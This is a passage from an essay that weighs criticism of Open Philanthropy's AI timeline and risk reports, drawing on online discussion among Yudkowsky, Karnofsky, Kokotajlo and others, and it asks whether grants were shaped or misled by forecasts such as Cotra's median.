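Yudkowsky objected to the content of Open Philanthropy's reports, whereas Garfinkel had worried that people were acting on arguments nobody had written down. Yudkowsky took Cotra's median of 30 years and Carlsmith's 5% as typical of Open Philanthropy's beliefs, and thought it had promoted those beliefs at the expense of saner ones. He compared himself to someone on a sinking ship who is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats when a man in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces that, by his own expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as the next week.

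As evidence about funding, he recalled staff telling him that the two reports were representative and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those views. Refuting him would require showing that people with shorter timelines or greater fears had controlled substantial funding, or had received the organization's public backing, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made such opinions respectable. He did not count internal debate as counterevidence, because he thought an organization could tolerate dissent without acting on it.

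In the thread below Yudkowsky's post, a researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI accepted that the organization's beliefs around 2020 were roughly a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin, but doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research. The researcher argued that funders usually plan for early and dangerous scenarios, even unlikely ones, because their help can matter most there. The researcher also remembered a staff member who refused to share an opinion so that grantees would not shape their own views to match it. Another commenter estimated that most of the money for AI safety had gone to scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. This commenter relied mainly on Karnofsky's 2016 post and admitted offering no evidence about beliefs on misalignment.

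Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, also replied. He now gave transformative AI a better than even chance of arriving by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier forecasts might count as bad. But he had thought a 10–50% chance by 2036 was plenty of reason for urgency, and had spent a lot of time asking what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. He compared himself to a trader, who has to decide whether to buy a share and how to hedge the risk but does not need an exact forecast of its price. He also thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse grants, because many of them wanted less work on policy.

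These replies are plausible, but they defend Open Philanthropy by implying that its reports mattered less. If staff were already planning for AI within ten years, few grants would have changed if Cotra had reached a different median. Yudkowsky did not name any grant that someone had lost because of a report. One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI up to $1.5 million but chose $500,000 because of the signal a larger grant would send. It made that grant in 2016, four years before Cotra's draft.

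Yudkowsky suspected that the organization had settled on whatever opinions would win approval from people whose respect it wanted. The timing of Davidson's later model could seem to support this, since it implied much earlier dates than Cotra's and came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who had worked on the model replied that the basic version was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release.

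Yudkowsky also suspected that forecasters told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. A commenter objected that forecasters who wanted to agree with their funder would have predicted much higher training costs. Cotra had projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Yudkowsky partly accepted the objection and thought somewhat less of superforecasters as a result.

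His charge is less well supported where it concerns Oxford. According to a participant in Yudkowsky's discussion on another forum, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute each gave a median date for AGI in a 2017 exercise, and the median of those dates was 2034. The philosopher Toby Ord, a prominent Oxford effective altruist, expected AGI in about 15 years.

A commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but did not want others to know, because they feared this would encourage people to build AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, some influential beliefs were still as undocumented as those Garfinkel had complained about, and the first detailed public forecast gave longer timelines than some insiders believed. Cotra's draft did mention in its footnotes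 that advisers she respected had shorter timelines.

### Whether the reports misled anyone

Kokotajlo is the best example of a reader who used Cotra's work to reach a different conclusion. He called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared its framework to climate scientists' models. He replaced each input in her spreadsheet with one he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years.

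Yudkowsky objected that if Cotra's model can yield either 2030 or 2050, people must be starting with a hunch and choosing inputs to fit it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Another commenter doubted that Cotra had influenced Kokotajlo's later forecasts as much as he said.

Kokotajlo used the report to reject its own date, which I think counts against the claim that it could only mislead. But we can learn little from his experience about people who remembered only the number 2050. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI agreed that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, but attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Nobody in the discussion could count how many readers had checked the inputs and how many had simply adopted the date.

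### The links that no report examined

According to Carlsmith, someone early in the programme summed up its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Davidson did not address "AI fast" at length until 2023. A funder who accepts all four hypotheses still needs a reason to think that grants will help, and none of the six reports gives one.

Karnofsky's plan for 2021 included working out what the risks of transformative AI implied for current priorities, but the report on power-seeking left out what anyone could do about those risks. In the same plan, he put Open Philanthropy's evaluation of its own impact on hold and expected no significant progress on it that year.

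Open Philanthropy published hundreds of pages on when transformative AI might arrive but no comparable report on how much its grants would reduce the risk, and an error about the grants can matter more. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years, and a grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if it does and by 0.02 points if it comes later. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.036 points. If the chance of early arrival is only 10%, the expected reduction falls by about a fifth, to 0.028 points. If the grant is instead half as effective as the funder thought, the expected reduction falls by half, to 0.018 points.

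A grant could even do harm. Yudkowsky thought that funders who treated the danger as distant tended to pay for papers that did more harm than good. If he is right, a higher probability of early AI makes those grants worse. Another participant brought up Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, which later became one of the leading AI developers.

The reports also leave open how to compare AI with other causes. Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy divided its money among several worldviews, which differ over how much weight to give animals and people who do not yet exist. A funder can give each worldview a share of the budget in proportion to how plausible it seems, or measure everything on a single scale. On most versions of that scale, nearly all the money goes to protecting the very long-term future. The choice of approach could affect the AI budget more than Cotra's median date does.

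Even on the second approach, preventing a catastrophe is worth far more if the world later becomes safe. Cotra considered this an important part of the argument. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century. It would survive nine more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from this century would add only one. If the risk instead disappears after this century, getting through it safely could secure millions of years. No report in the series estimates how likely the world is to become safe.
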